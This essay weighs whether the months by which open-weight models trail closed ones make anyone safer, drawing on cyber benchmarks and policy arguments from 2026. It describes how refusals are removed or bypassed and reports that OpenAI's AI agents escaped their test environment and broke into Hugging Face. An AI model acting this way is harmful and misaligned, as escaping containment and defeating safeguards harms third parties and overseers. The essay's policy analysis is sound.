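# The Skeptical Case That the Open-Weight Lag Buys Little Safety

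## Open-weight models and how far they trail closed ones

An open-weight model is an AI model with trained parameters, called weights, that anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model is available only through its developer's service. The strongest closed models are ahead of the strongest open-weight ones. The open-weight lag is how long it takes an open-weight model to match a capability after it first appears in a closed model. Estimates from 2026 range from about two to ten months.

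Some researchers and government bodies treat the lag as time for defenders to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes available without safeguards. Sceptics reply that the lag adds little safety. Both arguments depend on what publishing the weights changes and how long the lag is.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A language model's weights are the very large set of numbers that are adjusted during training until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the file of weights and enough computing hardware can run the model without further contact with the people who trained it. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions for its model Kimi K3 three days after unveiling it, because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. Krywko explained in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) that publishing the weights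 would let other organisations host the model on their own machines and modify it.

Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's servers, where most safeguards operate. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse: training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring, checking identities and banning users. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to help with something its safeguards are meant to block, for instance by presenting the request as part of a fictional story. When the developer of a closed model discovers a jailbreak, it can tighten the filters, ban the accounts involved or, as a last resort, withdraw the model.

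Once the weights are public, those options are gone for good. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes this point in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and adds that copies can circulate on unmonitored private systems. Refusal training remains in the released weights, but it is easy to undo. One way is fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Another is "abliteration", or altering the model to remove its tendency to refuse, which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) warns of in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Many users want a model outside its provider's control so that they can keep their data in-house, adapt the model to their own work, and rely on it without fear that the provider will change or retire it.

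Abilities also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. This copies part of what the stronger model can do without requiring access to its weights.

Much of the evidence on the lag concerns hacking. A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its makers did not intend. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses a flaw to gain access or control. A patch fixes the flaw.

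### Counting the months

To measure the lag, researchers take an open-weight model's score on some test, find the first closed model that reached that score, and count the time between the two releases. OpenAI released its closed model o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model of similar ability, on 20 January 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) therefore puts R1 130 days behind.

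A lag counted this way keeps growing until the next open release. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, even though neither it nor the closed model it matched had changed.

The method also counts a closed model's lead only once an open-weight model has caught up, so it leaves out leads that nobody has matched yet. The most important of these belongs to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from Anthropic that appeared in April 2026. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and keeps a separate version for cybersecurity. Mythos Preview scores 165 on the cybersecurity version. Six months after it appeared, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, as Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026).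 So in October nobody could say how long that lead would last, and an average of past lags is only a rough guide to it.

Calculations of the lag treat release dates as more exact than they are. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, according to the joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026). Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weights for Kimi K3.1 Pro came eleven days after the announcement, which AsiaOne covered in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Closed models can have staggered launches too, as when Google DeepMind gave partners Gemini 4 Argon 13 days before the public got it. Moving a release date by two weeks makes little difference to a seven-month lag but a considerable difference to a two-month one.

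Six models come up again and again in the argument over the lag.

| Model | Developer | Access | Date | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Closed | April 2026 | Mantell and Stewart |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Closed | 23 April 2026 | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Open-weight | 16 June 2026 | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Open-weight | Announced 16 July 2026, weights promised by 27 July | UK AISI / CAISI |
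| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Open-weight | 14 August 2026, at first for selected partners only | Axios |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Open-weight | Announced 24 October 2026, weights 4 November | AsiaOne, Raschka |

### The estimates

Epoch AI has tracked the lag in general ability the longest. In October 2025 it found that the best open-weight models trailed by three months on average, or about 7 points on its index. In May 2026 it put the average since January at four months and 8 points, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar lag of 4.4 months, based instead on the evaluator METR's measurements of the length of task that a model can complete half the time. CAISI's figure is longer, at six months. It judged GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026, to be about level with GPT-5.2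 from the previous December.

In July 2026, AISI published results from two kinds of hacking test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher, at levels from technical novice to expert. GLM-5.2 performed about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. The second was a "cyber range", a simulated company network in which the model must carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models of January to September 2025.

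In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI, gave GLM-5.3 a cyber score of 160. That put it between the closed leaders of the spring, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). By October the closed leaders had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

The latest figures are Raschka's from December. On a general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed closed models by 93 days on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, trailed them by 177 days.

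Tests of different abilities disagree on whether the gap is closing, and together they show no trend in either direction. AISI's cyber tests suggest that it narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. Epoch AI's general average lag rose from three months to four, and a comparison across 17 benchmarks also found that the gap has grown since R1 appeared in January 2025.

### Why the estimates differ

The largest known source of disagreement is whether model developers could have seen the test. Public benchmarks leak into training data, and developers tune their models to do well on them. In the 17-benchmark comparison, made in 2026 from about 110 data points, the estimated lag was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Part of that difference may be an artefact, because testers often run Chinese open-weight models through third-party hosts to keep their questions private,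 and a badly configured host can lower the scores.

CAISI's results show the same pattern, and CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so a faulty host cannot explain them. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing faults in real software, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. Some of the wider gap will come from PortBench being harder, which leaves stronger models more room to score higher. Still, Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and on PortBench it scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

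A developer's choice of tests can greatly change how far behind an open model appears. Axios reported in August that GLM-5.3 beat both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. That result alone would suggest no lag, but two months later Epoch AI measured one of six to seven months. Estimates for older models conflict too. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, while SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* treats the same release as the point when open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was then more than a year old.

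AISI's estimate of the lag also varies with task length, from four months on short tasks to nearly seven on the long attack. AISI treats the second figure as weaker evidence, because it has few ranges and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. The lag also depends on the threshold for success. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in April 2026. Kimi K3 finished it in July, in one attempt out of ten, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. If finishing once is enough, the lag was about three months. A better guide to what an attacker could rely on is a test in which models write exploits for 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on it, against an average of 76.2% for the leading US models. It never gained full control of the target,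 whereas those models did on 20 of the 41 flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

All of these counts measure the lag behind closed models that outsiders know about. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer. The frontier can also move without a new product. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second range that no earlier model had solved. The institutes tested the closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, to find the most they could do. They therefore measured the lag in raw ability, which is not the same as the gap between what the public can get from closed and open models.

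When closed models improve quickly, a constant lag in months hides a widening gap in ability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models in the title solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which was current in August, never solved it.

Open-weight models small enough for consumer hardware trail the closed frontier by longer than the largest open-weight models do. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. Models that do fit on consumer hardware reach the level of the closed frontier within a year, according to August 2025 research listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. This longer lag applies to a lone amateur with a gaming PC, but not to a criminal group that can rent servers to run the largest models.

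### A lag that arises by itself and a delay that someone imposes

Nearly all of the lag measured so far is natural. Open-weight developers publish their models when they are ready, but they finish later than the leaders because they have less computing power or are partly learning from the leaders' products. No one chose the four-month gap, and there is no guarantee that it will last.

An imposed delay is one that someone chooses, such as a government temporarily forbidding the release of certain weights or a developer holding back a finished model. Z.ai's partners-first launch of GLM-5.3 was a small imposed delay. Moonshot limited what Kimi K3.1 Pro could do, rather than when it came out, by removing material related to hacking from its training data. Moonshot says the model scored 81.0% on the company's internal cyber test, against 90.5% for a similar version trained with that material.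 The weakened model still beat its predecessor. Its 64-day lag in general ability probably understates how far behind it is at hacking.

Governments have imposed few restrictions on open-weight models so far. Mozilla reports that Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The White House's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. In October, China proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding flaws. The controls were still a draft open for public comment when AsiaOne reported on them.

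A policy should get credit only for the delay it adds to the natural lag. A hypothetical rule might bar anyone from publishing weights until 90 days after a closed model first reached the same level. By Raschka's counts, it would have delayed Kimi K3.1 Pro by 26 days and Llama 3.1 405B by 19. It would not have delayed Kimi K3 (95 days behind at release), DeepSeek-R1 (130) or Amazon Ergo (175), because each was already more than 90 days behind.

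## The case that the delay protects people

The window argument is the claim that the lag makes people safer because defenders can use it to prepare. Its supporters seldom write out every step. Pieced together from what they have published, it runs like this:

1. A dangerous capability appears first in a closed model. AISI, which has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023, finds that the most capable ones "have consistently been closed weight".
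2. The developer's safeguards hold back most misuse of that model. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the filters that Anthropic runs against bioweapons requests "highly robust even against sophisticated adversarial attacks".
3. Defenders use the time. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, credit Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview with giving trusted defenders "a head start".
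4. Nobody can recall published weights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a July 2026 statement for Anthropic that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn".
5. Therefore each month of lag lowers the total harm.

The argument favours caution because a developer who waits too long can still publish the weights later, but one who publishes too early cannot recall them.

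The closed models' lead is the best supported of these premises, since nearly every measurement of the lag confirms it. But a model's release date only roughly marks when an ability arrives. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), researchers could already, without such models, find many of the bugs that Mythos found, and the security firm Aisle claimed that its own AI agents were beating Mythos in several tests.

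The premise about safeguards rests on a comparison with open models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Monitoring by providers also matters. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that private AI agents could transform cybercrime because a gang could direct teams of them through each stage of a break-in. Anthropic has documented operations of this kind, but no provider would be monitoring a gang that ran the model on its own servers.

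### Who relies on the argument, and how firmly

The idea predates the current alarm about hacking. In November 2024, when Epoch AI put the lag at about a year, TIME quoted its view that the lag "provides a window for policymakers and AI labs to assess frontier capabilities" before open models have them. That sentence was about assessing capabilities and included no claim about defences. Elizabeth Seger of the British think tank Demos told TIME that if the gap widens, regulators can concentrate on closed developers, because anything worrying will turn up there first. If it narrows, she said, they have to think about regulating open development, which has no central body to regulate.

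AISI made a more specific claim in July 2026. It called the gap a short "preparation time" for defenders who have the most capable closed systems, before the same abilities "might" become available without the same safeguards. AISI gave this as one reason the gap matters, but did not estimate how much harm the extra time prevents.

Anthropic acted on this argument in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview to only about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that similar abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely, so the makers of critical software needed to find its flaws first. The second is that Anthropic lacked safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs, and planned to test new ones on a less risky model. So in this case,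 restricting access did more to limit misuse than filters did. Simon Willison, a software developer who did not have access, thought the risks credible and called the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

Anthropic's estimate of the window may have been too long. In June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Less than four months later, Fasano and colleagues wrote that such models "have now arrived", and gave GLM-5.3 as the example. But that example covers only one company, and in October GLM-5.3 was still five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cyber index, so whether the window had closed by then depends on the criterion used.

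OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, makes the most urgent version of this case. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models. Brockman concluded that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do. In August, he told other organisations in *The Defender's Window* that "the defender's window is open now" and that they had to automate much of their security work within months. He warned that an open-weight model due at the end of the month seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name the model, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that his link led to GLM-5.3's launch page.

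Brockman also described how fast preparation can go. He asked GPT-5.6 Sol to check his personal website, and it found 13 security issues in about 15 minutes, then fixed them in about an hour. Most defenders look after something more complicated than a static web page. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted by The Next Web, says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. If that is right, defenders need a head start just to keep up with attackers.

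### Amodei's argument from biology

Software is fairly favorable to defenders, who can write a fix and distribute it over the internet. Amodei argues that biology is much less favorable. In July 2026, more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, signed an open letter supporting open-weight models. Amodei agreed with much of it but disputed the claim that broad access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more.

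He argues that making a biological weapon has so far taken rare expertise. The people who have it usually have a career and a lot to lose, and few of them want to kill strangers. A sufficiently capable model could give that expertise to someone who has the motive but not the training, and guide them through weeks or months of work, much as technical support helps a customer fix a computer.

Once an attacker releases a contagious agent, it spreads by itself. Defenders have to detect the outbreak and organise vaccination and treatment for very large numbers of people faster than the infection spreads. Amodei calls this a multi-year task in the best case, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the US government's crash programme for Covid-19 vaccines. He concludes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that preventive safeguards will be the main line of defence until technology shifts the balance. He is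 more hopeful about hacking, where he thinks defence could keep up if it received enough investment.

Amodei presents all this as a worry. He wants developers to settle the question by testing models before release, which is also his alternative to a ban. He concedes that the unskilled attackers who would gain most from AI may lack the patience for months of laboratory work, and he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one is widely possible. But he expects the risk to add up across millions of people over a few years, and a single successful attack could kill millions.

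If Amodei is right about the asymmetry between attack and defence, there is a strong reason to keep such abilities out of published weights altogether. There is much less reason to value a natural lag of four or seven months, because a defence that takes years will not be ready when the open model arrives. The lag could help with quicker measures. Amodei supports making companies screen orders for synthetic genes, for instance, and lists better protective equipment and early detection among the defences worth building. If the danger accumulates over time, each month of lag also means one less month of exposure to an unguarded model. That reduction is worth having, but it would not close the gap that worries him.

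### Alexander's six months, and his case against a ban

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes himself as neutral on open-weight AI. He values the lag but advises against spending much effort on extending it.

Alexander puts the closed models' lead at about six months. He writes that if the closed models are aligned, meaning that they reliably act as their makers intend, and the open ones are dangerous, the closed models will have six months to warn people, prepare for the danger and work out a strategy. His claim is about AI systems turning against humans, not about criminals. It also assumes that developers have solved alignment, which Alexander says nobody currently knows how to do. He adds that the lead has stayed at about six months for several years, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures of about a year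 in 2024 and three to four months since.

His argument about crime is political. The public resents paying to prevent a disaster but demands action after one, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He concludes that campaigners should press for action in advance only where waiting for the first small disaster, which he calls a foreshock, would be too late. A superintelligent AI planning a takeover would hide its intentions until it was ready, so there might be no foreshock, and preparation has to start now. Criminal hacking, by contrast, would do some billions of dollars of damage, and governments would clamp down long before the internet collapsed.

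Alexander extends this to bioterrorism, with less confidence. Most bioterrorists are bad at it, and the median death toll of the non-state incidents on Wikipedia's list is zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he expects a panicked government to ban everything as soon as an AI-assisted anthrax campaign kills two people. He thinks fighting for a ban before then would use up all of the AI safety movement's political capital and still fail, because the coalition for open weights is large and convinced of its cause. He also agrees with the coalition in part, writing that only open weights can make an AI truly its user's property, and he wants it to have a chance to show that it can prevent even a small disaster.

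The strongest counterargument, which he raises himself, is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that nobody may attempt an attack in the time between the twofold and the thousandfold improvement. He replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should get people's attention by then.

A ban passed after the first deaths could stop the next model, but people would also still have copies of the one the attacker used. Alexander's plan works only if governments react before anyone publishes a far more dangerous model. The lag makes this more likely, because the first foreshock may come from a closed model, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

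### Prevention, postponement and learning

"The lag protects people" can mean that it prevents harm, postpones harm, or gives people time to learn. These claims require different premises, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The most ambitious claim is that the delay prevents attacks. Defenders find and fix flaws while attackers lack the same tools, so by the time an open-weight model catches up, the attacks it would have made possible no longer work. Anthropic has something like this in mind when it hopes for a permanent advantage for defenders, as does Brockman when he writes that the internet could become more secure than it has ever been. The claim holds only if closed models lead, their safeguards work and, most importantly, defenders fix the flaws that are found, since attackers can still exploit a known flaw until it is fixed.

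Anthropic's own account gives reason to doubt that a delay of months is enough. In April it said that defending the world's software might take years. By June its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the bottleneck had become checking, disclosing and patching them. About 200 organisations then had or were about to get access to Mythos Preview, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need similar tools. But a short delay can still prevent some attacks, because every fix that users install closes one way in, even if thousands of others stay open.

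Postponement requires less of defenders, because attacks come later even if defenders do nothing. But it depends on the safeguards on closed models. If they fail badly, attackers can start with the closed model, and the lag postpones very little. If they hold, criminals who depend on open models will stay some months behind where they could have been, for as long as AI keeps improving. This reduces the harm done by any given date, but not necessarily the total harm from a particular capability, because that harm may simply start later.

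Even if a closed model's safeguards sometimes fail, its developer can learn what attackers want and how they work by seeing them misuse it. This argument depends on closed models being ahead and on release being irreversible, which makes such knowledge more useful before release than after. For example, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public test of exploit-writing was hard enough to measure it. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that academic researchers had since produced two, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The US and British institutes used ExploitBench in July to assess Kimi K3. In August, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the same test, against 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 78.0% for Claude Mythos 5. People could therefore see an open-weight developer's jump in ability before the weights were out. But this learning also carried risks, as OpenAI's agents escaped from the ExploitGym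 environment on their way to Hugging Face.

Such knowledge reduces harm only if someone can and will act on it. Axios reported that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, and used the time to test the model and strengthen its controls. Fasano and colleagues ran their tests after the release and found that simple techniques still got past the safeguards most of the time.

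## The case that the delay protects little

Critics of the window argument, often grouped together in public as defenders of open weights, agree that a lag of some months adds little safety, but for different reasons. Some believe that nobody can stop capabilities from spreading, and others that the weights are only part of what an attacker needs. Some think the useful defences lie outside the model, and some see the concentration of AI in a few companies as a danger in itself. Several writers hold more than one of these views, and few think the lag has no value.

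### If capabilities spread anyway, defenders should have them

Joshua Saxe founded the team at Meta that tested the hacking abilities of frontier models, and recently left to co-found Abundant Security. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (1 July 2026), he argues that stopping the spread of these abilities would take more cooperation than the United States and China have managed over Taiwan, Iran or climate change. Attackers already have capable open-weight models and can train them further for hacking. Saxe thinks what matters is who adopts AI, how they adopt it and how fast.

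He thinks defenders can win that race. They outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before they release it. They also have more to gain, because they were already losing. In Saxe's experience, when a company hires a skilled team to test its security, the team usually gets in. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, he also argues that if a shortage of undiscovered flaws had been holding attackers back, AI tools that find such flaws should have produced a visible surge in break-ins, and he saw none. But Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro all came out after his July post, so he was judging from weaker open models then.

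Saxe would make the best closed models widely available, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse. Defenders would use them to fix the neglected, basic weaknesses that let most attackers in, such as exposed administration pages, outdated software and accounts protected only by a password. He accepts that locking down a frontier model may one day make sense, and says he would support it if the evidence justified it.

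Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity policy newsletter, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026). He also argues that ordinary hacking no longer requires a frontier model. He cites a young man in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks, often with vague prompts that showed little skill. Uren thinks the man could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, on his own machine. If so, the lag makes no difference to this kind of crime, because open models are already good enough for it. Uren concedes that nobody can yet tell an open-weight model to carry out a whole campaign unaided, so the lag could still matter for more demanding attacks. He wants governments to prepare for everyone having a Mythos-level model on their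 desk, and to focus on securing public and private systems.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) make an academic version of this argument in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. Skilled labour used to be so scarce that attackers reserved tailored attacks for valuable targets. According to the paper, AI agents remove that limit because an attacker who can try thousands of targets profits even if few attempts succeed. Since safeguards do not constrain an attacker who runs an open-weight model, Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to develop offensive abilities of their own.

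Delay may still be useful even if the spread is inevitable. Supporters of the window argument also expect capabilities to spread, which is why they want defenders to prepare. Saxe mainly objects to restrictions on closed models, because these keep the tools from defenders as well. The natural lag doesn't restrict defenders in this way, so most of his argument gives no reason to want it shorter.

He wants more American open-weight models for a different reason, which is the risk of depending on Chinese ones. He asks readers to imagine 80% of the AI work in liberal democracies running on models under indirect Chinese control, with permission to execute commands on companies' servers. He concedes that stronger American open models would help attackers work unobserved, but thinks dependence on Chinese models is a much greater risk, though he quantifies neither.

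### An attacker needs more than the weights

Nathan Lambert, who has helped build open language models, responded to the announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 with Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He argued that using a model of that class requires someone to train it and publish the weights, a "harness" (the software that gives the model tools and lets it act on their results), and enough computing power to run it. He added that Anthropic had probably made advances in the harness that outsiders could not see.

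Lambert roughly estimated the cost of running a model the size of Mythos. He guessed, partly from its price, that Mythos might have about 8 trillion parameters, and that running a model that large would take on the order of 100 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, at about $10,000 a day. He warned readers not to rely on these numbers. He argued that many more people can download such a model than can run it, so publishing one would strengthen the best attackers without helping every teenager on the internet.

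A price of $10,000 a day would keep out amateurs, but probably not a state or a large ransomware gang. The barrier is also lower for the open models released so far. Saxe calculates that GLM-5.2 runs on eight of the newer H200 chips, and he expects a black market in which criminals sell each other access to privately hosted models. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, an interview recorded after the Hugging Face break-in, he says that a machine small enough for a bedroom can already run a trillion-parameter model. GLM-5.2 is weaker than Mythos, so the two estimates don't directly conflict, but they suggest that computing costs will hold attackers back for only a limited time.

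Operational skill may be a more durable obstacle. Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) describes how Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to put such a page online and get people to visit it. In the same essay, Lambert reconsiders his earlier claim that the world would have been more or less "fine" if Mythos had been released with open weights in April.

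In his April essay, Lambert opposes any general ban on open models because a country that imposed one would lose its influence over the technology. But he allows that hacking may prove to be the ability that makes releasing weights "morally grey". He wants researchers to measure whether open models are keeping up at hacking, and to check independently how much Project Glasswing has achieved. If open models keep up and defences remain weak, he would monitor that specific ability and perhaps try to regulate it.

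### The places to stop an attack lie outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that safeguards in a model are limited. Whether a capability is harmful depends on context, which the model often lacks. Their example is phishing, in which an attacker tricks an employee into giving away a password. The attacker collects personal details from social media, picks a target, has the model write a persuasive email and then uses the stolen password. The request for the email looks much the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, because only the attacker's own software connects the steps, and the model has no access to it. Developers therefore have to let some criminal requests through or obstruct a lot of honest work.

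Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong "downstream" of the model, where an attack reaches its target. Against phishing, these include email filters, browser warnings and staff training. If they are right, the lag is less valuable, because criminals already have some access to capabilities that exist only in closed models, and downstream defences will also work against attackers with open models.

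Phishing is a favourable example for Narayanan and Kapoor, though. A request for help making a pathogen more contagious is probably easier to recognise than a request for a persuasive email, and Amodei's claims about robust filters concern requests like the first. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that trained refusals can slow casual attackers. For biology, too, they would rather put the main defences downstream, where people buy materials and order genetic sequences.

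Their essay is better known for the claim that AI will change the economy slowly because organisations take years to adopt new technology. But in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they write that an attacker can cause harm without going through that slow process. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a given tool helps attackers or defenders more. As a precedent they cite fuzzers, programs that feed software vast numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws at a scale no person could match, and although anyone could download them, they became a standard tool of defence.

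In the same essay, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that trying to keep capabilities from spreading can gain "at most a few months". Nuclear controls had some success because a bomb requires enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable material bottleneck. To gain more time, governments would have to restrict open weights and even access to the most capable closed models, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect these government powers to keep growing. They also worry that if a cheaper training method suddenly put powerful models within everyone's reach, a society that had relied on restriction would have few other defences.

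Their alternative is resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They would, for example, pay people to report flaws and provide AI-assisted security testing to schools, hospitals and power grids that cannot organise it themselves. But this is slow work that depends on laws, budgets and many agencies, and they admit that the US federal government "isn't exactly well known for being competent" at it. They also accept that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time. That is close to the window argument. A few months help mainly if people use them to build resilience.

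### Closed control as a danger

Some sceptics would object to the delay even if it prevented attacks, because of who holds the technology in the meantime. One technical argument, from Narayanan and Kapoor, is that when many products depend on the same model, a weakness in it exposes all of them, just as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the world's many Windows machines. Hugging Face, which has a commercial interest in openness, similarly argues in *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* that only one organisation can fix the flaws in a closed program, while attackers with AI are getting better at finding them from outside.

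The other argument is political. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, illustrates it in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) with events from June that year. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards. When a request touched on a risky subject, a weaker model answered instead. Anthropic told users about the switch unless the subject was distillation. Two days later, it apologised and made those switches visible too. On 12 June, Amazon told White House officials about a jailbreak in Fable. The White House then placed Fable and Mythos under export controls that covered all foreign nationals. Anthropic found the rule too complex to comply with and withdrew both models from everyone, including the defenders who were using Mythos to find flaws.

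The episode shows that users can lose access to a closed model within days, for reasons that have nothing to do with most of them. The Stimson Center adds that countries that see this happen may choose Chinese AI instead. It also argues that restriction diverts money and attention from security, and notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. It does not show that restriction led to the proposed cut.

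People who hold this view want competition among developers and continued support for open models. Narayanan and Kapoor also want several regulators instead of one. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction "may have been the right choice" for Mythos, the first model of its kind. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that open releases would make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if one ever arrived. They think such an AI is unlikely enough to favour openness for now, but want governments to be ready to change course.

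Delay concentrates power, and that harm is separate from the question of how many attacks the delay prevents. Someone could accept the whole window argument and still think the harm outweighs the benefit. In a lecture at Harvard in October, *Open Language Models* (2026), Lambert listed four reasons why people support open models: business interest, scientific progress, fear of concentrated power and a belief in freedom. Each would still hold if the lag were proven to save lives. Perrigo reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026) that even OpenAI and Google, two leading sellers of closed models, signed the July letter against a ban on open weights.

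### The precedent of GPT-2

In early 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the full version, fearing that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released the weights in stages over nine months, starting with less capable versions, according to *Staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. OpenAI later told the NTIA, a US government agency, that it used stages to give people time to study the models and discuss their effects. It published the full weights after seeing no significant misuse.

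Lambert cites this history as a warning. The alarm over GPT-2 passed, and so did a similar alarm when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. People seem to have predicted disaster from open weights too early in the past, so anyone who predicts it now should say exactly what harm they expect.

But GPT-2 cannot show whether a delay works. Nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything on the first day, and if there was little misuse to prevent, even a perfect delay would have prevented little. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that Chip Huyen, an engineer then at Nvidia, thought the staged release was of little use because others could easily replicate the model. That objection is weaker for a model that few organisations can train.

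Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* (2026) considers the original fears well founded, given the AI-generated spam and scams that came later. Lambert himself describes those earlier risks as more hypothetical, but the weakness of the world's software as plain to see.

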